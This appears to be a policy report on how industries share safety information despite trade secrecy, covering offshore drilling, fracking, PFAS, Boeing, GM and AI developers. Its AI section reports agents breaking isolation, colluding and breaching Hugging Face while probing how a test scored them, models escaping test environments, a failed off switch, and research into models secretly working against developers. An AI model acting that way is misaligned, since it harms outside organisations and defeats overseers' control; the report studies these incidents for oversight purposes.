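BSEE can use anonymous statistics to write rules that apply to every rig. For example, it lengthened the interval between required blowout preventer inspections from 14 to 21 days and kept the longer interval when it revised its rules in 2023 (Insurance Journal, 2023). If a fault is equally likely to appear on any day and only an inspection reveals it, it goes unnoticed for an average of 7 days under the old interval and 10.5 days under the new one. BSEE can use figures on how crews find failures to weigh this delay against the cost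 of more frequent inspections, without knowing any rig's name.

Anonymous statistics are much less useful when the problem is one badly run rig. Suppose 40 rigs use the same seal, and the published total is 20 seal failures in a year. If 20 rigs had one failure each, the seal itself may be faulty, and BSEE can warn everyone who uses it. But if one rig had 15 of the failures, its crew may be installing or maintaining the seal badly, and BSEE needs to know which rig it is.

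If 40 rigs used the same seal and one of them had most of the failures, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS) could publish that without naming the rig, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) could then inspect all 40. But if only three rigs used the seal, people in the industry might be able to work out which one it was, so BTS would have to withhold the finding. Only about 60 rigs work in the Gulf, so BTS probably has to leave out a lot of detail that it could safely publish about a larger industry.

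BSEE can still find a dangerous rig by inspecting rigs and investigating some incidents itself, and CIPSEA does not stop it from using what it learns that way. Its rules also require operators to notify the manufacturer when well control equipment fails, so the manufacturer can correct a faulty design even if BSEE never learns which rig reported the failure. But the manufacturer can't do much about a careless crew, and BSEE may not inspect the right rig in time.

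A SafeOCS report from January 2026 shows how much BTS can publish without naming companies. It reviews how one type of valve, which shuts off a well below the surface, failed between 2017 and 2024. According to the SafeOCS website, BTS worked with manufacturers to group valves with similar design features, even if different companies make them. An operator can therefore check whether valves like its own tend to fail, and why, which a single total for the whole industry would not show.

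It is less clear whether SafeOCS has changed what companies do. The news updates on its website from 2024 to May 2026 describe reports, conferences, improved forms and online charts of the data, but no case of a company replacing a part or changing a procedure because of a finding. Such changes may have happened without publicity, and the valve report is too recent to judge. But the main reason to think the program is valuable is still the plausible idea that companies will use better information when they have it.

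### The dispute over direct reports

BSEE has changed its mind several times about whether it should receive the failure reports itself.

| Rule | Who receives reports on well control equipment | Deadline for investigating a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | BSEE, with SafeOCS as an option from October | Complete within 120 days |
| 2019 | BTS, on BSEE's behalf | Start within 120 days |
| 2023 | Both BTS and BSEE | Start within 90 days |
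| 2026 proposal | BTS only | Start within 120 days |

BSEE made some of the strongest criticisms of the 2019 arrangement. In *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2022), it proposed to stop using BTS for these reports. BSEE had found BTS's analysis valuable, but it might not learn of a failure or trend until BTS sent its annual report. Direct reports would help BSEE respond sooner and identify companies with unusually many failures, which could be a sign of poor maintenance. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group that had sued over the 2019 rule, also wanted BSEE to receive the reports.

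Seven trade associations, including the National Ocean Industries Association, opposed BSEE's proposed changes to this section of the rule (NOIA, 2022). In *Response to the proposed 2023 Well Control Rule*, Adamek (2022) explained the case for keeping BTS. Companies had wondered whether they could trust the government with unredacted data, and CIPSEA seemed to have solved the problem. Adamek, a retired oil industry engineer who has reviewed data for SafeOCS, knows the system well but is not a neutral judge of it. Only three operating companies commented on the proposal, according to Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on offshore regulation, and they largely repeated the trade associations' views.

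The argument from trust is stronger for near misses, which companies volunteer, than for equipment failures, which they have to report. Confidentiality might make the required reports franker about causes, but it doesn't guarantee this. In 2017, companies most often blamed wear and tear. That may usually have been true, but it is also a convenient answer for a company that has neglected its equipment.

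BSEE's final rule in 2023 kept BTS's role but considerably weakened the protection by requiring companies to send the failure data to BSEE as well. BTS still can't give BSEE a company's name, but BSEE now gets the name from the company. BSEE is not a statistical agency under CIPSEA, so if a newspaper requests BSEE's copy, BSEE has to rely on ordinary FOIA exemptions, such as Exemption 4, to withhold it.

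In February 2026 BSEE proposed to end the direct reports. It called them duplicates in *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) and expected no harm to safety, since it would still have access to results and trends. It estimated that the whole proposal, which also relaxes some other paperwork, would save the industry $43,441 a year, or roughly $1,700 per operator if there are still about 25. In August 2026 the proposal was still the newest entry on the rule in the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. BTS continues to collect the reports and invited comments on the program until June 26, 2026.

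One of BSEE's complaints from 2022 is less serious now that SafeOCS updates its public dashboards every month. But faster statistics don't help BSEE find the companies with the most failures, and BSEE did not explain how it would find them without direct reports. It also did not claim that companies had become less frank since 2023, which would have been a much better reason to end direct reports than saving $43,441. BSEE could let companies report routine leaks only to BTS and require direct reports only of failures that disable a blowout preventer or release fluid. Companies would avoid most of the duplicate work, and BSEE would still learn which rigs had the most dangerous failures.

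## When companies withhold safety information as proprietary

A chemical maker that leaves an ingredient's name off a safety data sheet has to state that it is withholding something. Many companies that keep a hazard to themselves state nothing at all, yet people often call both practices trade secrecy. In the earlier example, a solvent swelled a seal and jammed a chemical company's relief valve. The company could keep outsiders from learning about the fault in four ways:

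1. It could protect a real trade secret that contains a hazard, by withholding the solvent recipe.
2. It could claim more than the secret, by marking the whole report confidential, including the make of the valve.
3. It could conceal the fault without claiming anything, by filing the report away and telling no one.
4. It could buy silence. If the valve later injured a worker, the company could settle her lawsuit on condition that she never discussed the evidence.

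Only the recipe involves a real conflict between safety and protecting know-how. When a company's secrecy claim is too broad, somebody needs to be able to check it. Preventing concealment requires a duty to report and a way to catch companies that ignore it. When companies pay people to stay silent, there need to be limits on what a settlement can hide.

### Fracking fluid

In hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, companies pump fluid into rock at high pressure to release oil or gas. The fluid is mostly water and sand, with small amounts of additives, some toxic. Inside Climate News' *Fracking Companies Keep 10% of Chemicals Secret, EPA Says* describes FracFocus, an industry-backed website where companies list the ingredients but can withhold those they consider confidential.

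EPA (2015) found that 70% of the disclosures it analysed withheld at least one ingredient, although companies had withheld only 11% of the individual entries. The median disclosure listed 14 additives. If companies withheld each additive at random with a probability of 11%, about 80% of disclosures that long (1 − 0.89¹⁴) would withhold at least one. The 70% figure matters more to a resident with a well, since she can't easily test her water for a chemical whose name she doesn't know. The agency also lacked the names, so it left the withheld ingredients out of its analysis and could list only the chemical families of some, according to slides by EPA (2015).

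Fracking companies argue that rivals could work out a formula from the names of its chemicals alone, which is plausible for an unusual additive. But *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* (Graves and Katyal, 2021) reports that companies in Texas claimed confidentiality 10,120 times in 12,140 reports. Such a high rate suggests that many companies claimed secrecy out of habit. Some claims probably protected real secrets and others were probably overbroad, but the counts don't show which.

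After a fire at an Ohio fracking site in 2014, chemicals leaked into a tributary of the Ohio River and more than 70,000 fish died. Halliburton took at least five days to tell state and federal officials what its fluids contained, and local water authorities never learned the identity of every chemical. As in the Elk River spill, officials had to judge whether the water was safe without knowing what was in it. Graves and Katyal cite a 2015 count that found at least ten states let well operators withhold secret ingredients from medical staff treating exposed patients. OSHA's rule would not allow this in an emergency.

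### PFAS and the 737 MAX

PFAS are long-lasting synthetic chemicals, and DuPont used one of them, PFOA, to make Teflon. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, warned DuPont that PFOA had caused birth defects in rats. DuPont then checked seven babies born to exposed employees and found that two had eye or facial defects. By 1984 it also knew that PFOA had reached drinking water near its plant in West Virginia. DuPont told neither the EPA nor the people drinking the water.

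DuPont did not need a trade-secret claim to withhold what it knew about PFOA. Such a claim would not have helped, because the Toxic Substances Control Act required companies to report evidence of substantial risk and did not protect health and safety studies as confidential. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle the EPA's complaint that it had failed to report this information. A panel of scientists later found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

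Confidentiality designations did obstruct the work of two EPA investigators who found signs in water samples that the chemicals replacing PFOA behaved much like it, according to reporting that Graves and Katyal cite. A new compound's identity may well be a real trade secret, unlike the finding that an old one harms people.

Boeing also concealed information about MCAS, a flight-control program on the 737 MAX that could automatically push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about when MCAS could activate. The FAA therefore left MCAS out of its report on pilot training, and airlines' manuals did not mention it. Two 737 MAX jets crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 after faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS, killing 346 people. Boeing had told airlines about MCAS before the second crash,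 so secrecy explains that crash less well than the first.

Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, later asked the FAA for Boeing's technical submissions so that independent experts could judge whether the repaired plane was safe. The FAA withheld much of the material under Exemption 4, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for the agency in 2023. Boeing's source code could plausibly help a rival, but a description of which sensors the program relies on, and what happens when one fails, would be much less useful to a rival and much more useful to a safety engineer. If the FAA withheld both, it protected more than Boeing's trade secrets, but outsiders can't tell whether it did without seeing the documents.

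### The General Motors ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other GM cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, so that the engine stopped and the airbags might not inflate. In 2006 a GM engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, which made the change hard to notice.

Brooke Melton died in a Cobalt in 2010. Her parents sued, and their expert found the difference by comparing old and new switches. GM settled with the family on confidential terms in September 2013 and began recalling cars the following February. GM's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

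GM kept the settlement private without having to call the defect a trade secret, because the family agreed to the terms. Families in that position have good reasons to accept, since they get compensation without the delay and risk of a trial. But a trial would have made the expert's evidence public, so the settlement left other owners worse off, though they had no part in it.

It is unclear how many lives an open settlement would have saved. GM's engineers had known about the switches for years, and GM later admitted to prosecutors that it had hidden the defect from NHTSA. NHTSA also considered investigating in 2007 but decided against it. GM's failure to report probably did more harm than the settlement, which came only five months before the recall.

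Judges can also keep safety evidence from the public. *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (Morten, 2023) cites a Reuters investigation which found that judges had sealed material that companies claimed, often wrongly, was a trade secret. The sealed material included evidence that some GM sport utility vehicles were prone to deadly rollovers.

### The case for overriding secrecy

Graves and Katyal argue that companies are turning trade-secret law, which exists to regulate competition, into a general right to be left alone. They call this a shift from secrecy to "seclusion". They object mainly that much of the information companies claim was never a trade secret. A rival can't use the fact that a company broke a safety rule to make a better product, and nobody can sell or license that fact. Compiling such facts doesn't make them a trade secret either, unless the combination itself is useful to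 a competitor. On this view, to qualify as a trade secret, the file of known faults discussed earlier in this report would have to contain more than a list of embarrassing events.

Some hazardous information really is secret, however. One proposal is for courts to recognise "thin" trade secrets. Under this approach, courts would favour disclosure when a claim barely qualifies as a trade secret and the public has a strong interest in the information.

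Morten also argues that many regulators can legally disclose even valid trade secrets. The Trade Secrets Act forbids officials to release secrets without legal authority, but the laws that set up agencies such as the EPA, FDA and NHTSA often provide that authority. The Federal Trade Commission is a notable exception. In 2016 the agency that regulates medical laboratories published an inspection report on Theranos, a blood-testing company that had cited trade secrets in trying to keep the report confidential. Outside experts concluded that Theranos's device was unreliable, and the company soon voided or corrected tens of thousands of test results.

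Morten does not want agencies to publish everything. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency can't release a record to a toxicologist and refuse it to a competitor. But an agency that discloses information on its own initiative can choose who receives it and on what terms. It could proceed like this:

1. A researcher applies, giving her qualifications, her purpose and her plans for keeping the data secure.
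2. She signs an agreement not to use the data commercially or pass them on, and to report any danger she finds.
3. The agency lets her search the data on its own system without copying them.

For fracking, Morten suggests that the EPA could tell a community group whether the fluid at a particular well contains a given chemical, and how much, without revealing the rest of the recipe. This would help only groups that already know which chemicals to ask about. A rival posing as a community group could also ask about hundreds of chemicals in turn to work out the recipe, so the agency would have to check applicants and limit their questions.

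Several agencies already run such schemes. The US National Institutes of Health has shared thousands of sets of medical data with approved researchers, and Morten knows of no reported misuse. That is encouraging, but the NIH's conditions mostly protect patients' privacy, and competitors have more to gain from a stolen formula than from a medical record. Canada's drug regulator is a closer comparison because it can give researchers companies' trade secrets for non-commercial work on public health. The researcher Peter Doshi obtained unpublished data on Tamiflu and other products without signing a confidentiality agreement, and a Canadian court upheld his access. The ruling was good for research, but companies may conclude that courts won't always uphold the conditions on such access.

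### Incentives, candour and property

Companies object that disclosure will discourage them from testing their products. It could, because rivals would use the results without paying for them. Barring rivals from using the results, or charging them, deals with that problem. But a company might also avoid a test because a bad result would drive away customers and attract lawsuits, and restrictions on rivals don't address that. DuPont ran tests while it could keep the results secret, and it might have run fewer if it had expected to publish them, though the secret results did little to help the people drinking the water. It is better to require the tests, as the FDA does before it approves a drug.

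A second objection to disclosure is that companies will tell regulators less. Morten replies that regulators rarely depend on goodwill, because they can refuse to approve a product or demand the records. The 737 MAX case weakens this reply, because Boeing needed the FAA's approval and its pilots still misled the agency. It weakens the companies' objection equally, because the pilots were not frank even though the FAA protected manufacturers' secrets. Confidentiality helps more when workers report their own mistakes, as they do to INPO.

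Companies also argue that their secrets are property. After *Monsanto*, a government that states its disclosure rules in advance has a fairly strong defense, but it can still lose. In 2002 the federal appeals court for New England struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made the ingredients of each cigarette brand public. Fracking companies could make a similar argument about their fluids. Morten thinks the Massachusetts ruling fits poorly with the Supreme Court's later treatment of *Monsanto*, and Kapczynski (2022) points to largely forgotten cases in which the Supreme Court rejected trade-secret claims that conflicted with the public's right to know. Disclosing secrets only to vetted users weakens the property argument, because a secret that no competitor has seen keeps most of its value.

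### What an employee may reveal

Regulators can't ask for a document they have never heard of, so they often depend on employees to report concealment. Since 2016, section 1833(b) of Title 18 has given people immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court filings made under seal. Congress based the clause on the proposals in Menell's *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection*.

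If the clause had existed while GM was hiding the ignition switch defect, it would have protected an engineer who took the switch drawings to NHTSA in confidence, because hiding a known safety defect from the agency is illegal. It would not have protected him if he had given them to a newspaper or to Brooke Melton's parents. Nor does it cover a worker who thinks a fracking additive is dangerous but has no reason to suspect that anyone is breaking the law. This gap is serious for hazards that the law does not yet address.

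The immunity also applies only to trade-secret claims, so employers can sue for breach of contract instead. It doesn't excuse breaking into files. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee had given company documents to his lawyer. The court treated the immunity as a defence that he would have to prove later, and ordered him to return or destroy the documents in the meantime. Menell criticised the decision because an immunity should spare employees from having to defend a lawsuit. Another federal court dismissed a similar claim in 2018, but an employee can't know beforehand which approach a judge will take.

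### Telling an overbroad claim from a sound one

The cases and the legal definition of a trade secret suggest five questions to ask about a claim:

1. Can the company point to the exact words or figures that are secret? A stamp on every page is a bad sign.
2. Could a competitor use them to make or improve something? Lost sales from bad publicity don't count.
3. Are they actually secret? Rivals may already know them, or be able to find them out by testing the product.
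4. Has the company offered the most informative version that still protects the secret, such as a range or a chemical family?
5. Would the person asking use the information to compete? A claim that is sound against a rival may be unreasonable against a doctor.

Someone other than the company has to judge whether the information it withholds is proprietary. In 2015 the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal government's land, adopted a rule under which it would decide fracking companies' trade secret claims itself, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in 2017.

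Suppose a company withholds the names of two additives as trade secrets. One is methanol, which EPA found in more than 65% of disclosures. Rivals would learn almost nothing from seeing its name, so the name isn't a valid trade secret, though the exact proportion might be. The other is a new polymer that no other company uses. Its name could lead a rival to the formula, so the company can probably justify withholding it from the general public. The company should still publish the polymer's chemical family and known toxic effects, and give its name to a doctor treating an exposed worker.

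## What AI developers share with one another

AI developers can warn one another about a hazard without publishing it. Six large companies exchange safety information under a private agreement, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and OpenAI has agreed to let outside evaluators work with its internal systems. These arrangements are new and mostly voluntary, and most of the evidence about their results comes from the companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into another company's systems. That incident gives some idea of what each arrangement could contribute.

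### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed the agreement in March 2025, and Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that they can share:

1. Vulnerabilities, which are flaws that someone could exploit. An example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.
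2. Threats, meaning attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it without permission, including who might be responsible and how they work.
3. Capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or operate without human direction.

A company that receives this information may use it only to detect threats, develop models more safely, plan for incidents, evaluate models, build safeguards, do safety research, write internal safety policies, monitor for misuse or find weaknesses in its own systems. The Frontier Model Forum set out these nine purposes in May 2026.

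This use restriction protects secrets differently from removing them before sharing. Suppose a developer finds that its new model became much better at breaking into computers after a particular kind of training. If it removes the secret first, it can tell rivals how good the model became and how it measured this, but not what the training was, so they can't copy it. Under a use restriction, the developer could describe the training too, making the warning much more useful because rivals could check whether their own plans would produce the same dangerous skill. But the developer would be relying on its rivals' promise not to use the method to improve their products, and couldn't easily find out if one broke it.

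Even an honest rival might find the promise hard to keep. The permitted uses include generating artificial training data to fix known safety gaps, and a technique for making better data for this purpose may also make the model more capable. Companies can also combine the two methods by removing the most valuable details and restricting the use of the rest. The Forum has published summaries of the agreement but apparently not the full text, so outsiders can't tell what happens to a member that breaks the rules, or whether a member that contributes nothing still receives the other members' warnings.

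The three categories may also leave out some near misses that other developers would want to know about. In September 2026, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), an automatic off switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. The fault was in the controls around the model, so it may not count as a vulnerability, a threat or a dangerous capability.

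*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update from the Frontier Model Forum, lists security flaws and collections of jailbreaks among the things that members had shared. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test data on questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. In May it wrote that the shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". This is plausible, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. But the Forum gave neither the number of warnings nor an example of a fault that one member fixed after hearing from another. It could publish a count without revealing anyone's secrets. Outsiders have been able to learn roughly how many incidents are in even the chemical industry's closed database.

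### Warnings about copying

The best-known exchange through the Forum concerns a threat to the companies' business. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information to detect distillation of their models. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and it often costs much less than building an equally capable model from scratch. Developers also distill their own models, but these three wanted to stop competitors, especially in China, from distilling theirs in breach of the terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

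*Adversarial Distillation* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) makes the safety argument that a copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told Congress that the danger is greater when a developer releases the copy openly, because criminals can then use it without any safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He added that no effort to secure US critical infrastructure would be effective unless it also dealt with distillation. The basic argument is sound, but this last claim goes too far, since a water company can replace its outdated software whether or not anyone copies an AI model.

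The companies also have a lot of money at stake. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to a person who described the findings to the press. It isn't clear that distillation takes a trade secret, because the copier works from answers that the company sells, much as a rival might buy a product and take it apart. But the exchange protects the know-how that a company gained from expensive training, whether or not a court would call it a trade secret.

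The safety and commercial motives don't always coincide. If a Chinese company copied a model together with all its safeguards, the safety argument would mostly disappear, but the American developer would still lose customers. If a hobbyist stripped the safeguards from a model that its developer had given away, the danger would remain even though nobody would lose a sale. The developers' exchange protects both safety and know-how, and the commercial motive probably explains why rivals were willing to take part.

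The exchange is weak evidence that developers will warn one another about their own failures. In the earlier example of two companies with similar reactors, each preferred silence because sharing cost it money and mostly helped the other. A warning about a copier also helps the sender, because it hurts a common opponent, and it contains nothing embarrassing. Even so, uncertainty about antitrust law has limited what the companies share.

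### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Under another proposal, companies would report what their own AI systems had done wrong. On August 4, 2026, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names as contributors Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat, all members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations.

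Members would have to report an incident if an AI system entered somebody else's system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also report some near misses. A company that believed its agent was working in a simulation would still have to report. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* gives the timetable:

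1. The company warns the affected organisations as soon as possible.
2. It sends SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
3. It publishes a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where appropriate.
4. It explains within 90 days what it has done to fix the problem.

The company would also have to preserve the evidence, including the agent's instructions, a record of its actions, and the permissions and passwords it had. SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend remedies, perhaps with ready-made tests that any company could run. The draft recommends independent governance, so that no single company or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could take part only as observers.

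Nvidia executive Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE was modeled on NASA's reporting system for pilots, and he compared the software that runs an agent and logs its actions to a flight recorder. This mixes up pilots' reports with airlines' separate analysis of recorder data. The difference matters for secrecy because an agent's full log, unlike a pilot's report, may show how a company instructs its agents and what tools it has built for them. Companies would be more likely to accept the plan if they could keep their logs and let SAFE's investigators examine them after a serious incident.

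SAFE also lacks the main incentive in NASA's system, a safe harbour for those who report incidents. Another Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but companies that support the draft may still be reluctant to file embarrassing reports under it.

The contributors named by the Linux Foundation do not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. According to Fladgate, all four had confirmed by the end of September that their models had got out of test environments. The Linux Foundation invited comments on a draft of SAFE in August, but no final version or incident report appears to have followed.

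### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried sharing more directly, with each running its own safety tests on the other's released models. Each relaxed some of its usual safeguards so that the other could test more thoroughly. Both published their results that August under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models overall. Nearly all the models from both companies were sometimes too ready to agree with users. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes.

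The exercise let each company look for faults that the other's tests might have missed, while revealing little of its own know-how. The testers saw how the models behaved, most of which customers can also see, but not the training data or code. But the companies remained wary of each other. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to its Claude models for breaking Anthropic's terms of service, while still allowing access for safety tests.

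A rival has good reason to look hard for faults, but two companies that can embarrass each other may learn to go easy on each other. The 2025 tests took place after release, so customers could already have run into any fault the testers found. Fladgate reports that Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, has proposed that competitors test one another's models before release. This would leave time to fix faults, but it would also show rivals how capable the next model was and roughly when to expect it.

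In September 2026, Mint reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a new agreement to test each other's models, with a rule against keeping data. Such a rule could protect both sides. Without it, a tester could keep thousands of answers from a rival's best model and use them for distillation, while the developer could keep the tester's questions and train its next model to pass the test. But nobody could return to the deleted answers to settle a dispute about a finding. The companies could solve this by having a neutral organisation keep a sealed copy.

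### Evaluators with access like an employee's

Developers can show outside evaluators more than they would show a rival, because evaluators have no competing model to improve. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators will get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers have, including source code, training data, saved versions of models and conversations with engineers.

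Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment (whether a model does what it should) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

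A rival that can only send prompts to a finished model can't answer most of these questions. It might see the model behave well in every test without learning whether OpenAI's monitoring would have caught bad behavior. Brundage and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication alone can't show whether a developer's safety claims are true, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation. They propose audits with deep, secure access to private information. These have four levels, ranging from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

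OpenAI's evaluators will have unusually deep access, but it seems to fall well short of the highest level. They receive what each evaluation requires, and OpenAI presumably has much influence over what that is. If OpenAI wanted to hide a problem, it could leave out the relevant system. Evaluators that depend on a company for access may also hesitate to criticise it harshly.

INPO does more than OpenAI to spread what evaluators learn, because some of INPO's evaluators return to other nuclear operators afterwards. OpenAI's evaluators will each study one part of a single company. Reports will follow, but Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. An evaluator that works for several developers could pass a warning from one to another, but only if its contracts allow it.

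Other developers have made less detailed promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House and agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Ten companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, have signed the Paris call, a declaration in which they promise to permit some independent testing and give early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta have not signed it, and that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce it.

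### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software, disclosed on July 16, 2026, that someone had attacked its systems. On July 20, OpenAI found that a large group of its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports too.

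METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them rather than to steal the answers.

Other developers can use these findings without learning how to build a better model. They can check whether agents in their own tests have found a way to communicate, and whether the scoring gives the agents a reason to attack it. OpenAI did not release the models' weights, the numbers from training that anyone would need to run a copy. The full record of the agents' messages does not appear to be public either. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI should have released that record, because the messages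 could help other developers detect similar coordination but might also help criminals repeat the attack or show rivals how OpenAI runs such large tests. OpenAI could reduce these risks by letting the Forum's members study the messages under a use restriction.

Each arrangement could have helped with a different part of the problem:

| Arrangement | What it could have contributed | Why it might not have helped |
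| --- | --- | --- |
| The Forum's agreement | A private warning to five other developers | Sharing is voluntary, and Hugging Face is not a member |
| SAFE | A duty to warn Hugging Face and report quickly | The draft came out three weeks after the attack |
| Mutual testing | A chance to notice that the models would break rules to score well | The 2025 tests did not involve large groups of agents |
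| Evaluators with internal access | Outsiders checking the isolation and monitoring beforehand | OpenAI might not have included this test in their work |

If OpenAI had belonged to SAFE and the deadlines had run from July 20, its confidential report would have been due on July 24 and a preliminary public report by August 19. METR's report came out on August 26. The draft rules would therefore not have made a detailed public account available much sooner, but other developers could have received a first report about a month before METR's.

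An earlier warning from another company might have helped more. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Anthropic had traced such breaches back to April. If Anthropic had noticed the first one immediately and told the Forum's other members, OpenAI might have checked its own test systems before July. But a company can't share an incident it hasn't noticed, so improving monitoring may matter as much as improving how companies share information.

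The August reports don't show that developers will volunteer bad news. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping the matter quiet once it knew the cause. ITPro reports that California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI and alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet, but if it is roughly right, the public has a detailed account of only a small part of what OpenAI knew.

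### The planned Standards Authority

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. An October report that the body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, had already launched remains unconfirmed, so it is safer to treat it as a plan.

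The Authority would set standards for how developers report safety incidents, support outside testing of models before release and accredit auditors, according to 李's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Its planners had not decided whether it should also test models itself, which a centre in the US Department of Commerce already does. They did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models. Some people in the industry feared that the standards would keep smaller competitors out.

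Common reporting standards would let people compare incident records across companies, which they can't do if each company decides for itself what counts as an incident. The FAA had the same problem with close calls between aircraft. Accredited auditors could also apply the same tests at every company, which OpenAI's separate agreements with four evaluators don't ensure.

Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US brokers. Most brokers that deal with the public have to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business, and a federal agency supervises FINRA itself. A private AI authority would have none of this legal power unless Congress or a regulator gave it some. Its founders could agree to penalties by contract,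 but a developer that disliked the standards could refuse to join.

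## AI reporting laws and their trade-secret exceptions

The planned Standards Authority would depend on developers' consent, and the White House accord is not binding, but some governments already require developers to disclose safety information. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect a year later, and the European Union's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Under each law, developers publish a general account of how they manage risk, report incidents to an authority in confidence, and can keep commercial secrets out of what they publish. The laws differ most in who else can see what a developer removes.

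### What developers publish and what they report in confidence

SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers of these models that have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces the risk and how it uses outside evaluators. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of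 its risk assessments and their results.

AI developers must send two kinds of confidential report to California's Office of Emergency Services, both exempt from the state's public records law. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines narrowly. Large developers must also summarize, normally every three months, any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. An earlier version of the bill would have made those assessments public, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. From 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about incidents. But so few companies train models large enough to fall under the law that readers may be able to guess which company had an incident.

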